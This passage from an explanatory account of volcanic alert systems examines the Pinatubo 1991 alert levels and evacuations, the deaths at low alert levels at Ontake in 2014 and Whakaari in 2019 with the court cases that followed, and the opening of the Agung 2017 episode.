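| 1 | Low-level earthquakes or other unrest | A disturbance of magma, faults or groundwater; no eruption imminent |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with positive evidence that magma is involved | Magma is probably intruding, which could eventually lead to an eruption |
| 3 | Relatively high and increasing unrest, with many shallow earthquakes, faster ground movement and more gas | If the trend continues, eruption possible within 2 weeks |
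| 4 | Intense unrest, with continuous tremor or many long-period earthquakes | Eruption possible within 24 hours |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress |

Long-period earthquakes shake the ground slowly and regularly, and scientists think they come from pressurized fluid in cracks. They are therefore a more specific sign of danger than the sharp earthquakes caused by breaking rock.

The scientists did not want to promise a prediction, because nobody had monitored Pinatubo before, nobody knew what signs had preceded its earlier eruptions, and no eruption this large had occurred anywhere since modern monitoring began. At Level 2, they thought an eruption within two weeks was unlikely. They described Level 3 as "possible within 2 weeks" to show that they no longer thought so, though they still considered an eruption within 24 hours unlikely. At Level 4, they offered no reassurance.

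Almost nobody read the scale that way. The press and the public first took Level 3 to mean that Pinatubo would erupt two weeks after the announcement. When the scientists explained, people concluded that it would erupt within the two weeks. Punongbayan and colleagues later thought that a Filipino phrase meaning "might occur" would have been clearer than the English "possible". The phrase would probably have helped, but the scale would still have looked like a countdown because its time limits shrank from two weeks to 24 hours.

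Officials understood the order of the levels and knew that Level 3 called for urgent preparations and that at Level 4 people near the volcano had to leave. Philippine civil defence and the American bases drew up contingency plans loosely tied to the levels. Only the director of PHIVOLCS, Raymundo Punongbayan, could change the level, so the field teams on opposite sides of the volcano could not announce different ones.

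On 17 May the team also showed the head of the Office of Civil Defense and the commanders at Clark a probability tree, a diagram in which each fork is a question with a probability for each answer. The tree covered whether the magma would erupt, how large the eruption would be, which way its pyroclastic flows would go and how far they would reach. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gave the chance of that outcome within a year. In an invented example, a 50% chance of an eruption, a 60% chance that an eruption would be large and a 30% chance that a large eruption's flows would reach the east side give a 9% chance of all three.

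The tree showed officials which questions mattered most and how unsure the scientists were about each one. But the numbers in it were subjective, and the team worried that they made the scientists' understanding look better than it was. The officials asked sensible questions, but Punongbayan and colleagues do not know whether anyone used the tree in a later decision.

Most people wanted a single best guess. The scientists explained the uncertainties to those who could use them and glossed over them for everyone else, because too much talk of uncertainty would have looked like incompetence. After a television interview on 27 May, colleagues told Newhall he had been too optimistic about predicting an eruption, while officials complained he had been too vague.

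Because the alert level did not show who was in danger, the team drew a hazard map in time for briefings on 23 May. Its members found time for an hour or two of fieldwork a day, looking for deposits of old pyroclastic flows and charcoal that a laboratory could date. All the past eruptions they could identify had been large, so they combined the deposits into one worst case, with Clark right at the edge of the danger zone. They told officials that they didn't know whether Pinatubo would erupt, but that an eruption would almost certainly be big.

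The team was determined not to repeat the 1985 disaster at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, where scientists had correctly identified the danger but key officials had not understood or believed them and were slow to act. At Pinatubo the team showed a graphic video of volcanic hazards to everyone from villagers to the president, and left copies behind. Many viewers first reacted with shock or disbelief, but the film gradually convinced some sceptics.

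### The decisions of early June

The table sets the alert levels beside the evacuations. The radii are distances from the summit.

| Date | Main evidence or event | Alert level | Evacuation radius | People moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Persistent earthquakes; first gas measurement | 2 | 10 km | About 5,000 since April, some of whom later went home |
| 3 June | More shallow earthquakes and ash | Kept at 2 | 10 km | No new evacuation |
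| 5 June | More earthquakes and ash; sudden drop in gas | 3 | 10 km | About 10,000 Aetas moved to camps |
| 7 June | Intense earthquake swarm under the vents | 4 | 20 km | More villages near the volcano |
| 9 June | Mistaken report of a pyroclastic flow | 5 | 20 km on all sides | About 25,000 in total |
| 10 June | Continuous tremor; gas output off the scale | 5 | 20 km | 14,500 more, from Clark |
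| 12 June | First large explosion | 5 | 20 km | Evacuation continued |
| 14 June | More frequent explosions | 5 | 30 km | 45,000 to 50,000 in camps, plus those from Clark |
| 15 June | Climactic eruption | 5 | 40 km | Many more fled during the eruption |

The team discussed Level 3 on the evening of 3 June and decided to wait. Earthquakes and ash had increased, but the volcano had fluctuated for weeks, and the scientists wanted to see whether the ash would persist and the earthquakes become shallower. Richard Hoblitt, one of the scientists, had warned the day before that the scale did not allow for an eruption with little or no further warning. The wait lasted two days, which in hindsight was a fifth of the time between the first clear increase in unrest and the first large explosion. That was a long delay for a team that still had sceptics to persuade.

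PHIVOLCS declared Level 3 on 5 June, after the gas output had dropped to 260 tonnes. It based the decision partly on observers' reports of a new lava spine that did not exist. In the announcement, PHIVOLCS said it might have to lower the level again.

On 6 June the earthquakes under the vents began to increase rapidly. They peaked late the next afternoon, when ash and steam rose 7 to 8 km, and PHIVOLCS declared Level 4. The following morning observers saw a lava dome 50 to 100 metres across, which confirmed that magma had reached the surface. Then the earthquakes beneath the summit almost stopped for 33 hours. Harlow and colleagues recall that some of the team felt they had overreacted, while others were sure the activity would return.

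It did return on 9 June, but the move to Level 5 that day rested on a mistake. Observers on the western side reported a pyroclastic flow. According to Wolfe and Hoblitt's *Overview of the Eruptions*, they had seen thin clouds of ash flowing down a valley, which look similar from a distance. The seismographs had recorded no matching explosion, and the clouds left no recognisable deposits. PHIVOLCS had already announced Level 5 by the time a flight over the volcano cleared this up. Newhall's lecture slides, *The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo and its muddy aftermath*, call the decision "premature, but helpful".

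It helped because more people left, raising the number of evacuees to about 25,000. Officials also moved one evacuation camp that was within reach of pyroclastic flows. On 10 June the Americans evacuated 14,500 people from Clark to the naval base at Subic Bay. The mayor of neighbouring Angeles City accused them of overreacting. The scientists stayed but moved their observatory 5 km to the far edge of the base, and Newhall thinks the move persuaded American officers that the danger was real.

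The scientists were less certain than Level 5 suggested. On 10 June they considered a large eruption with pyroclastic flows to the northwest highly probable. But they also saw a "moderate" probability of weeks or even years of slow lava and small explosions before any large eruption. In that case the highest alert level would have been in force for months, with tens of thousands of people in camps.

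### How well the time windows held

The first large explosion came seven days after the Level 3 declaration and the climax ten days after it, both within the level's two-week window.

Level 4 gave a 24-hour window for an eruption, but it stood for two days without an explosion, and the first large one came on 12 June, about five days after the declaration. Journalists complained that the prediction had failed. One military commander had made the more dangerous mistake of thinking that Level 4 gave him 24 hours to evacuate Clark, when it meant that he might have no time at all.

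Read literally, the eruption began within the Level 4 window, because a growing lava dome is an eruption and the dome appeared within hours of the Level 4 declaration. By the same reading, Level 5 was due on 8 June and was declared a day late. The scientists had originally intended Level 5 for large explosive eruptions but had dropped those words to keep the scale simple. By that original meaning, Level 5 was declared three days early.

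A shorter or stricter window would not have solved the problem. Strong tremor began at 3:10 am on 12 June and faded within about two hours. Weak tremor resumed at 8:41 am, and the first large explosion followed ten minutes later, sending ash at least 19 km high. Hoblitt had feared a sudden onset like this. If officials had waited for proof that an explosion was less than a day away, they would have had a few hours at best. People near the volcano were safe mainly because PHIVOLCS had raised the level too early by its own definition.

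Three more large explosions occurred over the next two days, each weaker than the one before, judging by the ash they left. The long-period earthquakes were getting larger, and the team kept telling officials that the biggest eruption was still to come, although the explosions alone might have suggested that the eruption was dying down. Thirteen more explosions followed at shorter and shorter intervals. The climactic eruption began at 1:42 pm on 15 June and lasted about nine hours, and the summit collapsed, leaving a caldera 2.5 km wide.

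### Deaths from wet ash

Pyroclastic flows covered almost exactly the area that the scientists had marked on their map. Punongbayan and colleagues put the death toll at 200 to 300, with only several tens killed by the flows. About 180 people died when roofs collapsed under wet ash.

Typhoon Yunya arrived on the day of the eruption's climax. Its rain made the ash much heavier, its winds spread ash in unexpected directions, and earthquakes shook roofs loaded with ash. The team had warned about ash but treated it mostly as a nuisance. It had also issued two versions of the map. One showed ash over the whole area, while the neater version for national officials and the press showed it only in the two directions the wind usually blows. Many people outside those areas were surprised when ash fell on them. On 14 June the scientists warned that the typhoon would change where the ash fell, but few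 of their warnings mentioned roofs.

Better advice might not have saved everyone. The way to prevent a roof collapse is to clear the ash as it falls, but Newhall points out that few people would climb up to shovel in a typhoon, in the dark, with lightning. Many had also sheltered in large buildings, whose wide roofs were more likely to fail.

PHIVOLCS recommended circular evacuation zones, although its own map showed that the danger followed certain valleys. The regional head of civil defence said that a circle drawn with a pencil on a string would be the easiest to understand, and a circle was quick to enlarge. However, some people left homes where they would have done better to stay and clear their roofs, and they used transport that others needed. PHIVOLCS announced the 40 km zone at 8 pm on 15 June because it feared pyroclastic flows, but the zone also got people out of buildings that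 might have collapsed.

Other sources give higher death tolls. Newhall later put the deaths in the eruption at about 400, and USGS gives more than 840. The counts may differ because only some include later deaths. Newhall's slides list about 500 deaths from measles in an evacuation camp and another 400 to 500 from lahars, the mudflows that rain set off in the fresh ash. If those figures are right, more people died of measles in the camp than in the eruption. These deaths are not an argument against evacuating, since the eruption destroyed many of the evacuees' homes, but they show that an evacuation plan needs vaccines and clean camps as well as buses.

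Estimates of the lives saved also vary. Punongbayan and colleagues believe that more than 20,000 people escaped certain death, while the USGS credits the forecasts with saving more than 5,000 lives and $250 million in property. The gap presumably reflects different assumptions about how many people would have fled without a warning once the explosions began on 12 June. *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs*, a USGS fact sheet, compares the savings with the cost of monitoring. Most of the people who moved before the first explosion had been away for a week or less when it came, whereas Guadeloupe's evacuation lasted four months.

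The warnings worked badly for aircraft. Authorities issued more than a dozen notices to pilots, but airlines were not prepared for ash so far from the Philippines. At least 17 commercial jets flew into the ash, which cost about $100 million. Alaska's colour code was just over a year old at the time.

### Who heard the warning

Within a month of the eruption, PHIVOLCS staff and local teachers interviewed 234 households from the evacuated zones. *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, reports that 71% had known of the danger before 9 June and 82% before the first large explosion. Some of these households had only noticed the signs themselves, so about a quarter of all households had received no warning from anyone by 12 June. The paper's summary gives a different figure, with 29% learning of the danger on 12 June.

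Evacuation orders reached 86% of households, but nearly a third of those got them two or more days late. Almost all the households that never got an order lived 20 to 40 km from the volcano, where the order came at the very end and covered more than 100 villages. 58% of households left when they were told to, and 11% left without waiting for an order. Another 23% delayed, 6% sent away only some of the family or let members go back, and five households never left.

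People stayed behind because it was harvest time, they had animals to look after, or they had no transport and could not walk far. Some trusted their god, Apo Namalyari, to protect them. One group of Aetas was ready to leave on 15 June but could not read the signs on the buses. After boarding the wrong bus twice, they were so embarrassed that they went back up the mountain.

The warnings worked best in communities where LAKAS, an Aeta organisation, was active. Everyone there received the warning, and all but one old man left promptly. They had seen the hazard video, and scientists had explained the danger to them in person. But members of LAKAS had also reported the first explosions to PHIVOLCS, so they may have needed less persuading than others.

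The survey could only include survivors. Tayag and colleagues consider this bias insignificant because so few people died. That seems fair for the overall percentages. But people who had missed or rejected the warning were more likely to be among the dead, so the survey is less informative about them.

### Coming down from Level 5

The scale included rules for lowering the alert level from the start. After activity fell, PHIVOLCS had to wait a week before going from Level 4 to Level 3 and 72 hours before going from Level 3 to Level 2. As at Long Valley, the rules were meant to keep the level from being lowered during a lull just before an eruption. Once magma is close to the surface, it has little rock left to break, and it may also lose gas, stiffen and pause. The 33 quiet hours on 8 and 9 June were such a lull. Some scientists thought they had overreacted, but even if they had won the argument,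 the rule would have kept Level 4 in force for a week, until after the first large explosions.

The alert scheme had no rule for leaving Level 5. PHIVOLCS kept the alert at Level 5 until 4 September 1991, the day of the year's last small explosion, and then lowered it straight to Level 3. In December it lowered the alert to Level 2.

In July 1992 earthquakes increased again, and PHIVOLCS went back to Level 3. Punongbayan and colleagues date the change to 6 July, and Tayag and colleagues to 9 July. On 14 July a new lava dome began to grow inside the caldera. Nobody on the team expected a repeat of 1991, and the gas output that day was only 130 tonnes. But a growing dome was an eruption in progress, so the scale's wording required PHIVOLCS to raise the alert to Level 5.

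The dome grew until 30 October, out of sight of the residents, and the alert stayed at Level 5, the highest, throughout. Rain was also setting off steam explosions in the hot 1991 deposits lower down the volcano. These looked like eruptions, but when people asked whether they were the reason for Level 5, PHIVOLCS had to say no. Punongbayan and colleagues think the episode probably lost them some of the trust they had earned the year before.

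Some local officials assumed that Level 5 meant what it had meant in 1991. PHIVOLCS advised people to stay out of the inner 10 km only, but one town council ordered evacuations up to 20 km because it saw no reason to wait for another eruption like that of 12 June 1991. A popular radio announcer, claiming PHIVOLCS as his source, told listeners that Pinatubo would erupt within 72 hours. In a second survey, of 130 households living 10 to 20 km away, 94% had heard the genuine warning by 14 July and 8% had received a false evacuation order. Word was clearly spreading better than in 1991, but the survey could not show whether people would have obeyed a real evacuation order.

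On 9 December 1992 PHIVOLCS lowered the level to 2 and introduced a revised scale.

| | May 1991 | December 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | If the trend continues, eruption possible within 2 weeks | New or renewed eruption possible, probably within days to weeks |
| Level 4 | Eruption possible within 24 hours | Magma close to or at the surface; large explosive eruption likely, possible within hours to days |
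| Level 5 | Eruption in progress | Large explosive eruption in progress |
| Wait before leaving Level 5 | No rule | 12 hours |
| Wait before leaving Level 4 | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Wait before leaving Level 3 | 72 hours | 2 weeks |

The new version removed the exact time limits and moved a growing dome or small explosions from Level 5 to Level 4. But under this scale the 1992 dome would have spent three and a half months at Level 4, which described a large explosive eruption as "likely", and the scientists did not think it was. The wording fitted a dome like that of June 1991, with gas-rich magma rising behind it, but not a dome of magma that had already lost most of its gas.

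### How much was luck

Thirty years later, Newhall, one of the leading scientists at Pinatubo, reviewed the ways the effort could have failed. In 1996 he had already described the margin of success as narrow, and he had since become more convinced of it.

Newhall believes that the magma could have stalled at any time until the end of May, in which case thousands of Aetas would have waited in camps for an eruption that never came. A small eruption would have brought severe criticism, because the team had told everyone to expect a big one. The eruption could also have exceeded the "worst case" on the map. After June 1991, geologists found that an eruption about 5,000 years ago had left several times as much material as the 1991 eruption, and that one about 81,000 years ago had left still more. An eruption on that scale could have killed several hundred thousand people, many of them outside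 the evacuation zones.

Luckily, the explosions of 12 June took place in clear weather, three days before the climax, and convinced many people who had ignored the scientists. About 39,500 people, including those from Clark, had left by 10 June, and around 60,000 to 65,000 had left by the evening of 14 June. Roughly a third of them therefore left after 10 June, many with the ash columns in view. Newhall is sure that more Aetas would have died if Pinatubo had gone straight to its largest eruption.

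The timing was nearly as tight. The American aid agency at first opposed sending the USGS team, and agreed only after two weeks and the ambassador's intervention. Another two weeks' delay might have put off the hazard map until 6 June, the day before the alert was raised to Level 4. PHIVOLCS also had many of its instruments at Taal, another restless volcano, and an eruption there would have left few people to watch Pinatubo.

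The team also missed some important evidence. In *Precursory Deep Long-Period Earthquakes at Mount Pinatubo*, White counts about 600 long-period earthquakes deep below the volcano in late May and early June, more than scientists had previously reported from all volcanoes of its type combined. Fresh magma was entering the reservoir from below. The software at Clark could not pick out these earthquakes, and the exhausted staff had no time to look for them.

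Preparation and good decisions mattered as well as luck. The two agencies had trusted each other since their work on the Philippine volcano Mayon in 1984, and the USGS had equipment ready because of earlier disasters. The scientists measured the gas, which kept them from dismissing the earthquakes as tectonic, and planned for the largest eruption they knew of. They also recommended moving people when there was about a 50% chance of an eruption, which was easy to justify by the cost-to-loss rule. That chance was four times Tomblin's estimate of the chance of a large eruption on Guadeloupe, and the scientists expected almost any eruption at Pinatubo to be large. The decision would have been just as sound if the magma had stalled, although Pinatubo might then have become a well-known false alarm like Guadeloupe.

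Raymundo Punongbayan took the greatest personal risk. He gave the public a simpler and firmer message than some of his colleagues thought the data supported, and several of them considered Level 5 premature. Newhall thinks a more cautious director would have issued the warnings late, and that Punongbayan could have lost his job if the volcano had not erupted, as a Philippine weather forecaster had over a smaller error. Officials who punish false alarms this way give the next director a reason to wait for better evidence, and at Pinatubo the last of that evidence came ten minutes before the first large explosion.

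## Ontake 2014 and Whakaari 2019: deaths at low alert levels

At Pinatubo the alert level rose early, and most of the people in danger had left before the main eruption. Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand erupted at low alert levels while visitors were close to the crater. Ontake was at Level 1, the lowest of Japan's five levels, when it erupted on 27 September 2014 and left 63 people dead or missing. Whakaari (White Island) was at Level 2 on a scale of 0 to 5 when it erupted on 9 December 2019 and killed 22 people.

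At Ontake, the agency in charge did not raise the alert level even though earthquakes had passed a written threshold for doing so. At Whakaari, the alert level described the volcano correctly but didn't determine whether tourists could land there.

### Ontake passes the threshold for Level 2

Ontake, in central Japan, had no recorded eruptions before 1979. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *御嶽山の噴火警戒レベル判定基準とその解説* (2025), which explains the criteria for each alert level, describes the eruptions of 1979, 1991, 2007 and 2014 as phreatic, or steam-driven. The 2014 eruption was the first since the agency introduced alert levels at Ontake in March 2008. Level 1 was labelled "normal", Level 2 meant people should keep away from the crater, and Level 3 meant they should keep away from the mountain.

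One criterion for Level 2 was 50 or more volcanic earthquakes in a day. Ontake met it more than two weeks before it erupted, with 52 earthquakes on 10 September 2014 and 85 the next day, according to the Tokyo High Court's judgment in a case that victims' families brought.

The criteria came with a note that they were a guide and that staff should consider other data as well. Staff mainly compared the new unrest with the unrest before the 2007 eruption. This time the instruments had detected no tremor (continuous shaking), no ground movement, and far fewer low-frequency (long-period) earthquakes. *Special issue “The phreatic eruption of Mt. Ontake volcano in 2014”* (Yamaoka, Geshi and colleagues, 2016) gives this contrast as the main reason the agency stayed at Level 1.

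The table lists the earlier episodes that the judgment describes.

| Year | Signs at Ontake | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 50 or more earthquakes in a day | No eruption |
| 1991 | Frequent tremor from 27 April | A very small eruption in mid-May |
| 1992 | 50 or more earthquakes in a day | No eruption |
| 2006–07 | Swelling, then more earthquakes from late December, with 164 on 17 January; tremor from 19 January | A very small eruption in late March |
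| 2014 | 52 and 85 earthquakes on 10 and 11 September; five low-frequency earthquakes by 24 September; no tremor until the last day | The eruption of 27 September |

In effect, the staff used a stricter threshold than the written one. They had some reason to, because the written criterion would have given false alarms in 1988 and 1992. They also had reason to expect more notice, since tremor began more than two weeks before the 1991 eruption and about two months before the 2007 eruption.

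But two of the four episodes with 50 or more earthquakes in a day ended in an eruption. Four cases are far too few to give a reliable probability, but by the cost-to-loss rule even a one-in-ten chance would probably have justified Level 2, which only kept people away from the crater. A closure at Ontake might have lasted for months, as the wait in 2007 did, and so cost more. Even so, the staff wanted a close match with 2007, the only eruption there with good records, before taking a fairly cheap precaution.

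### Two more occasions to raise the level

The staff reconsidered the level at least twice. On 17 September they emailed several outside experts about three low-frequency earthquakes and said they did not plan to raise the level unless something else changed. None of the experts objected. One, a professor, later testified that the email had made him uneasy but that he hadn't known enough to argue against it. The staff had little way of knowing about his doubts.

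At the weekly review on 25 September, a colleague showed that satellite positioning stations seemed to be moving away from the summit, as they would if the volcano were swelling. The evidence was weak. Two stations had moved 7 mm outwards in a month, but the one nearest the summit had moved only 2 mm, and not outwards. One of those first two sites had also shifted 6 mm in the same direction over the same weeks of 2013. Those at the meeting decided that they could not tell the movement apart from noise. After the eruption, Japan's national mapping agency looked at the data and could not say whether the volcano had swelled.

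This data mattered because slight swelling would have been a second sign from the list. Two of the earthquake instruments near the volcano, including the one at the summit, were also out of order. They belonged to Nagano Prefecture, which had agreed to share their data with the agency.

The agency publicly reported the increase in activity on 11 September, and the nearby village of Otaki passed the news to the mountain huts. But the village decided not to give climbers a full warning because the alert level had not changed, according to *Meteorological Service to be held account for the tragedy in Japan* (2014), from the Greek news site Proto Thema. The site is far from the events, so its account needs some caution. If it is right, the village gave the alert level more weight than the written notice when deciding what to tell climbers.

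### Ten minutes of clear warning

The eruption began at 11:52 am on a Saturday, during the first clear weekend after several rainy ones, when many hikers were near the summit. A somewhat larger eruption in 1979 killed nobody, so the death toll in 2014 was due in large part to timing.

Instruments picked up clear signs only about 10 minutes before the eruption, and the agency had issued no warning when it began. Yamaoka and colleagues review studies that reconstruct those minutes. Small earthquakes moved upwards beneath the crater and spread out along a north–south line, probably as hot water and steam forced their way towards the surface. About 25 seconds before the eruption, a crack opened between 0.3 and 1 km down, and the hot fluid appears to have rushed through it. Hikers saw nothing unusual until the eruption began. Tens of seconds later, rocks began to shoot out of the vent at more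 than 100 metres a second, and some landed as far as 950 metres away.

This sequence explains why a steam-driven eruption can come with so little warning. At Pinatubo, magma had to rise through kilometres of rock, causing weeks of earthquakes and gas emissions. At Ontake, the water that drove the eruption was already hot and close to the surface, so it had only a short distance to travel once a path opened. Pressure may have been building for weeks, but a small, shallow source moves the ground very little, and distant stations may not detect it.

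Researchers later found more signs in the September recordings. One team searched for faint earthquakes that matched the pattern of known ones, and found that activity had begun to increase on 6 September and that the proportion of small to large earthquakes had changed. Another team found that the earthquakes before the eruption pointed to unusual stresses in the rock, which suggests rising fluid pressure. These findings help explain the eruption, but the researchers already knew the volcano had erupted. They would need to examine quiet periods in the same way to learn how often the signs appear without an eruption.

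The agency raised the alert from Level 1 to Level 3 at 12:36 pm, 44 minutes after the eruption began, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Looking Back on the Mount Ontake Eruption*. By then a mountain hut had telephoned the fire service to report that about 40 people were sheltering there.

### What the Japanese courts decided

Families of the victims and some of the injured sued the national government and Nagano Prefecture for 376 million yen. In July 2022 a branch of the Nagano District Court ruled that agency staff had breached their duty by keeping the alert at Level 1 without properly considering the possible warning signs. It still rejected the claim because it was not convinced that raising the level would have led officials to close the mountain in time. Jiji Press' *御嶽山噴火、二審も遺族ら敗訴 気象庁の義務違反否定* (2024) reports that the district court gave particular weight to the ground-movement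 data.

How much time officials had to close the mountain depends on when the mistake was made. The staff discussed the ground movement on 25 September, less than two days before the eruption, and arranging a closure in that time would have been difficult. The families argued that the agency should have raised the level by the morning of 12 September, which would have left 15 days. But the earthquakes had become less frequent by late September, so an early closure would have saved lives only if officials had kept it in place through the lull, which is the kind of decision stand-down rules are meant to govern.

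The Tokyo High Court rejected the families' appeal on 21 October 2024 and overturned the finding that staff had breached their duty. It applied a lenient test, under which the decision not to raise the alert level was unlawful only if it was markedly unreasonable. The judges acknowledged that staff could well have raised the level on 25 September.

Much of the case concerned whether the threshold of 50 earthquakes was binding. The families said it was, because many of the agency's volcano staff were not specialists and needed fixed criteria to reach consistent decisions. The court pointed to the note that called the criteria a guide. The agency deleted that note after the eruption, but the judges held that the deletion reflected lessons from the disaster and did not change what the criteria had meant before.

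The families also argued that if staff could not rule out swelling, they should have raised the level to be safe. The court answered that a warning has to rest on an observation, not just on a possibility that nobody can exclude. This may be a correct reading of Japanese law, but it is less convincing as a policy for a dangerous summit, because keeping people away from a crater is a fairly small burden.

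Finally, the families said staff should have considered that it was still hiking season. The judges thought the level should depend mainly on how likely an eruption is, and hardly at all on the number of people near the crater. The cost-to-loss rule partly supports this view. Doubling the number of hikers doubles both the number in danger and the number of trips a closure would spoil. The ratio of cost to loss therefore stays roughly the same, and so does the probability at which closing is worthwhile.

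The High Court also found that the prefecture owed hikers no duty to keep its earthquake instruments working. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in January 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Marks 12th Anniversary of Mount Ontake Eruption*. The government therefore does not have to pay, but the rulings do not establish that its decisions were good ones.

### Changes at Ontake and across Japan

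A government working group met after the eruption and reported in March 2015. Nagano Prefecture's *噴火を契機とした御嶽山の火山防災対策* lists its proposals, which included:

- changing the label of Level 1 from "normal" to a reminder that the volcano is active;
- reviewing the criteria for raising and lowering levels;
- sending out a short bulletin as soon as an eruption begins;
- monitoring 50 volcanoes around the clock instead of 47, with more effort to catch early signs of steam-driven eruptions.

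Parliament revised the law on active volcanoes the same year.

The new label for Level 1 corrects a fault in the old one, "normal", which a hiker could easily take to mean safe. It meant only that the agency saw no reason to expect an eruption. The lowest level can never mean more than that at a volcano that may show warning signs only ten minutes before it erupts.

Access to the crater no longer depends on the level alone either. The agency lowered Ontake to Level 2 in June 2015 and to Level 1 in August 2017, but the restriction on entering the area around the crater stayed in force (The Japan Times, *Mount Ontake's volcanic alert level set lowest level following deadly 2014 eruption*, 2017). Officials could therefore keep people away from the vent without overstating the volcano's unrest.

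In May 2025, after more unrest that January, the agency revised the earthquake criterion again (Japan Meteorological Agency, *御嶽山の噴火警戒レベル判定基準の主な変更点*, 2025). Ontake now qualifies for Level 2 with 50 earthquakes in any 24 hours or 100 in ten days. The ten-day limit covers slower increases, such as 12 earthquakes a day for nine days, which would never have reached the old daily limit. It wouldn't have made a difference in 2014, because the earthquakes that year had already passed the old limit. The agency also deleted the note, and this change bears most directly on 2014, because staff who see 50 earthquakes in a day now have much less room to explain them away. It will probably also cause more false alarms like those the old criterion would have given in 1988 and 1992.

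### Whakaari at Level 2

Whakaari is a privately owned island 50 km off the coast of New Zealand's North Island and the country's most frequently active volcano. Two years before the eruption, Potter and colleagues wrote that about 25,000 tourists and tour staff visited each year. That is an average of nearly 70 a day.

GNS Science, the institute that monitors New Zealand's volcanoes, sets their alert levels. Level 2 means heightened unrest, and Levels 3 to 5 are for eruptions of increasing size. Level 2 was therefore the highest level GNS could set before an eruption began, however worried its scientists were. The scale's only reference to future activity was the phrase "potential for eruption hazards" at Level 2.

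The scale's designers left forecasts out because scientists can forecast some of New Zealand's volcanoes better than others. Forecasts for each volcano go in written bulletins instead. This avoided the trouble that Pinatubo's time windows caused, but it also meant Level 2 covered both a volcano that might stay restless for months and one that was about to explode.

People may have underestimated the danger because Level 2 looks mild on a scale that goes up to 5. A tourist would have had to know how the scale worked to see that Level 2 was the highest level possible before an eruption. The meaning of Level 2 at Whakaari had also changed. Until July 2014, New Zealand had a separate scale for its frequently active volcanoes, on which Level 2 meant an eruption.

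Level 2 was therefore the correct alert level for Whakaari under the rules on the morning of 9 December 2019.

### Who could have stopped the tours

The level carried no instruction about access. Potter and colleagues had advised organisations not to base their responses only on changes in the level, and to work out what information and how much notice each decision required. The advice is sensible, but it depends on somebody making that decision in advance.

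A family trust owned the island and leased it to Whakaari Management, a company run by three brothers. Bankside Chambers' *Overturning the conviction of Whakaari Management Limited* explains that the company gave tour operators permission to lead walking tours. Whakaari Management left risk assessment to the operators and relied on GNS Science for information about the volcano. The national safety regulator, WorkSafe, had approved audits of one operator, White Island Tours, before and after an eruption in 2016. Under this arrangement, a rise to Level 2 did not automatically stop the tour boats.

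Tongariro, by contrast, is in a national park. Two small steam-driven eruptions occurred there in August and November 2012, after less than a month of minor unrest, and nobody was hurt. A single government department runs the park and was clearly able to close a popular walking track, which it did, although tourism suffered.

WorkSafe prosecuted several parties after the Whakaari eruption, which also seriously injured 25 people. The District Court found that Whakaari Management was more than a passive landowner because it actively helped make the tours possible, according to Anderson Lloyd's *Whakaari Appeal Judgment* (2025). The court convicted the company of failing its duty to protect people at a workplace. The company was to pay a fine of NZ$1.045 million and NZ$4.88 million in reparation to victims, the journalist Natalie Akoorie reported.

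WorkSafe argued that the company should have obtained a risk assessment before it allowed walking tours, and that visitors should have had protective clothing and an adequate way to get off the island. None of these measures depends on predicting an eruption, and better clothing and a quick way out could have reduced the harm at any alert level.

On 27 February 2025 the High Court quashed the company's conviction. It decided that the company did not, as a matter of law, manage or control the workplace where the tours took place (Courts of New Zealand, *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand*, 2025). The court also found that the company would have met the duty that comes with managing or controlling the workplace if that duty had applied, according to the law firm Russell McVeagh's *Whakaari Management Limited has conviction quashed*. WorkSafe was considering its next steps when the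 ruling came out.

Justice Simon Moore said that if the company had been obliged to get a risk assessment from GNS Science, it would have understood that the risk of an eruption was growing, according to Newstalk ZB's *Owners of Whakaari/White Island Andrew, James and Peter Buttle have company's conviction*. The owner could therefore have learned more from a specific assessment than from alert level 2, but the law did not require it to ask for one. The ruling settles what this landowner owed to visitors, but not at what level of risk tours should stop or who should stop them.

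### What an automatic alarm would have to do

Tremor-detection software could raise an alarm without waiting for a meeting. At Ontake it would not have gained much time, because the tremor began only on the day of the eruption and clear signs came about ten minutes ahead. Some hikers could have reached a hut in that time if the alarm had reached them at once, but they could not have got off the mountain. On Whakaari, 50 km offshore, visitors would need enough warning to board a boat, or preferably to avoid landing at all.

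An alarm for Whakaari would therefore have to come hours or days ahead, and its value would depend on false alarms as well as hits. In an invented example, a volcano erupts five times in ten years, and an alarm that is on for 30 days a year catches four of the eruptions, each on a different day. Of the 300 alarm days, 296 pass without an eruption. The alarm is 80% accurate if only hits are counted, but a tour operator would see an eruption on about one alarm day in 75.

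Those odds could be good enough for a tourist island. Stopping tours on alarm days would cancel about 8% of the year's trips, and only one of the five eruptions would come on a day when tours were running. At Whakaari's average of nearly 70 visitors a day, about 2,000 people a year would miss their trip.

Such an alarm is hard to test because eruptions are rare. Four hits out of five could be partly luck, and a rule tuned on past eruptions will usually predict those better than the next one. A fair test would fix the rule first and then count every later alarm and eruption. Operators would also have to agree beforehand to cancel trips during an alarm, or it would affect access no more than Level 2 did.

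## Agung 2017: an alert raised, lowered and raised again

On 22 September 2017 Indonesia's volcano agency raised the alert for Mount Agung, on the island of Bali, to the highest of its four levels. More than 140,000 people left their homes. Agung had not erupted by 29 October, when the agency lowered the alert. It began to erupt on 21 November, and the agency raised the alert to the highest level again on 27 November.

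The fullest account is *The 2017–19 activity at Mount Agung in Bali (Indonesia)*, by Syahbana, Kasbani and colleagues (2019). Most of them worked for the agency or the American team that advised it, so they are judging their own decisions. They call the response a success overall but are open about the confusion it caused.

### Eight days to the highest level

Indonesian law ties each alert level to specific actions and funds. Children, the elderly and disabled people leave the innermost hazard zone at Level 3, and everyone leaves at Level 4. According to *Indonesia and Vanuatu* (2018), a report by the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC), Level 3 means a large eruption is possible within one to two weeks, and Level 4 means one is imminent, possibly within 24 hours.

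Agung had last erupted in 1963–64, when it killed more than 1,000 people. Residents felt the first earthquakes on 16 February 1963, explosions began about three days later, and the deadliest eruption came on 17 March. *Statistical Analysis of the Relationship Between Social Capital and Evacuation* (Matsumoto, Kuri and colleagues, 2018) quotes a report from the time that blamed the death toll on people's reluctance to leave and on the local government's failure to evacuate them quickly. That history was a strong reason to act early in 2017, but it also led people to expect an eruption within days.

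The table gives the agency's decisions in Bali time. The zones extended further in the directions where flows were more likely to travel.

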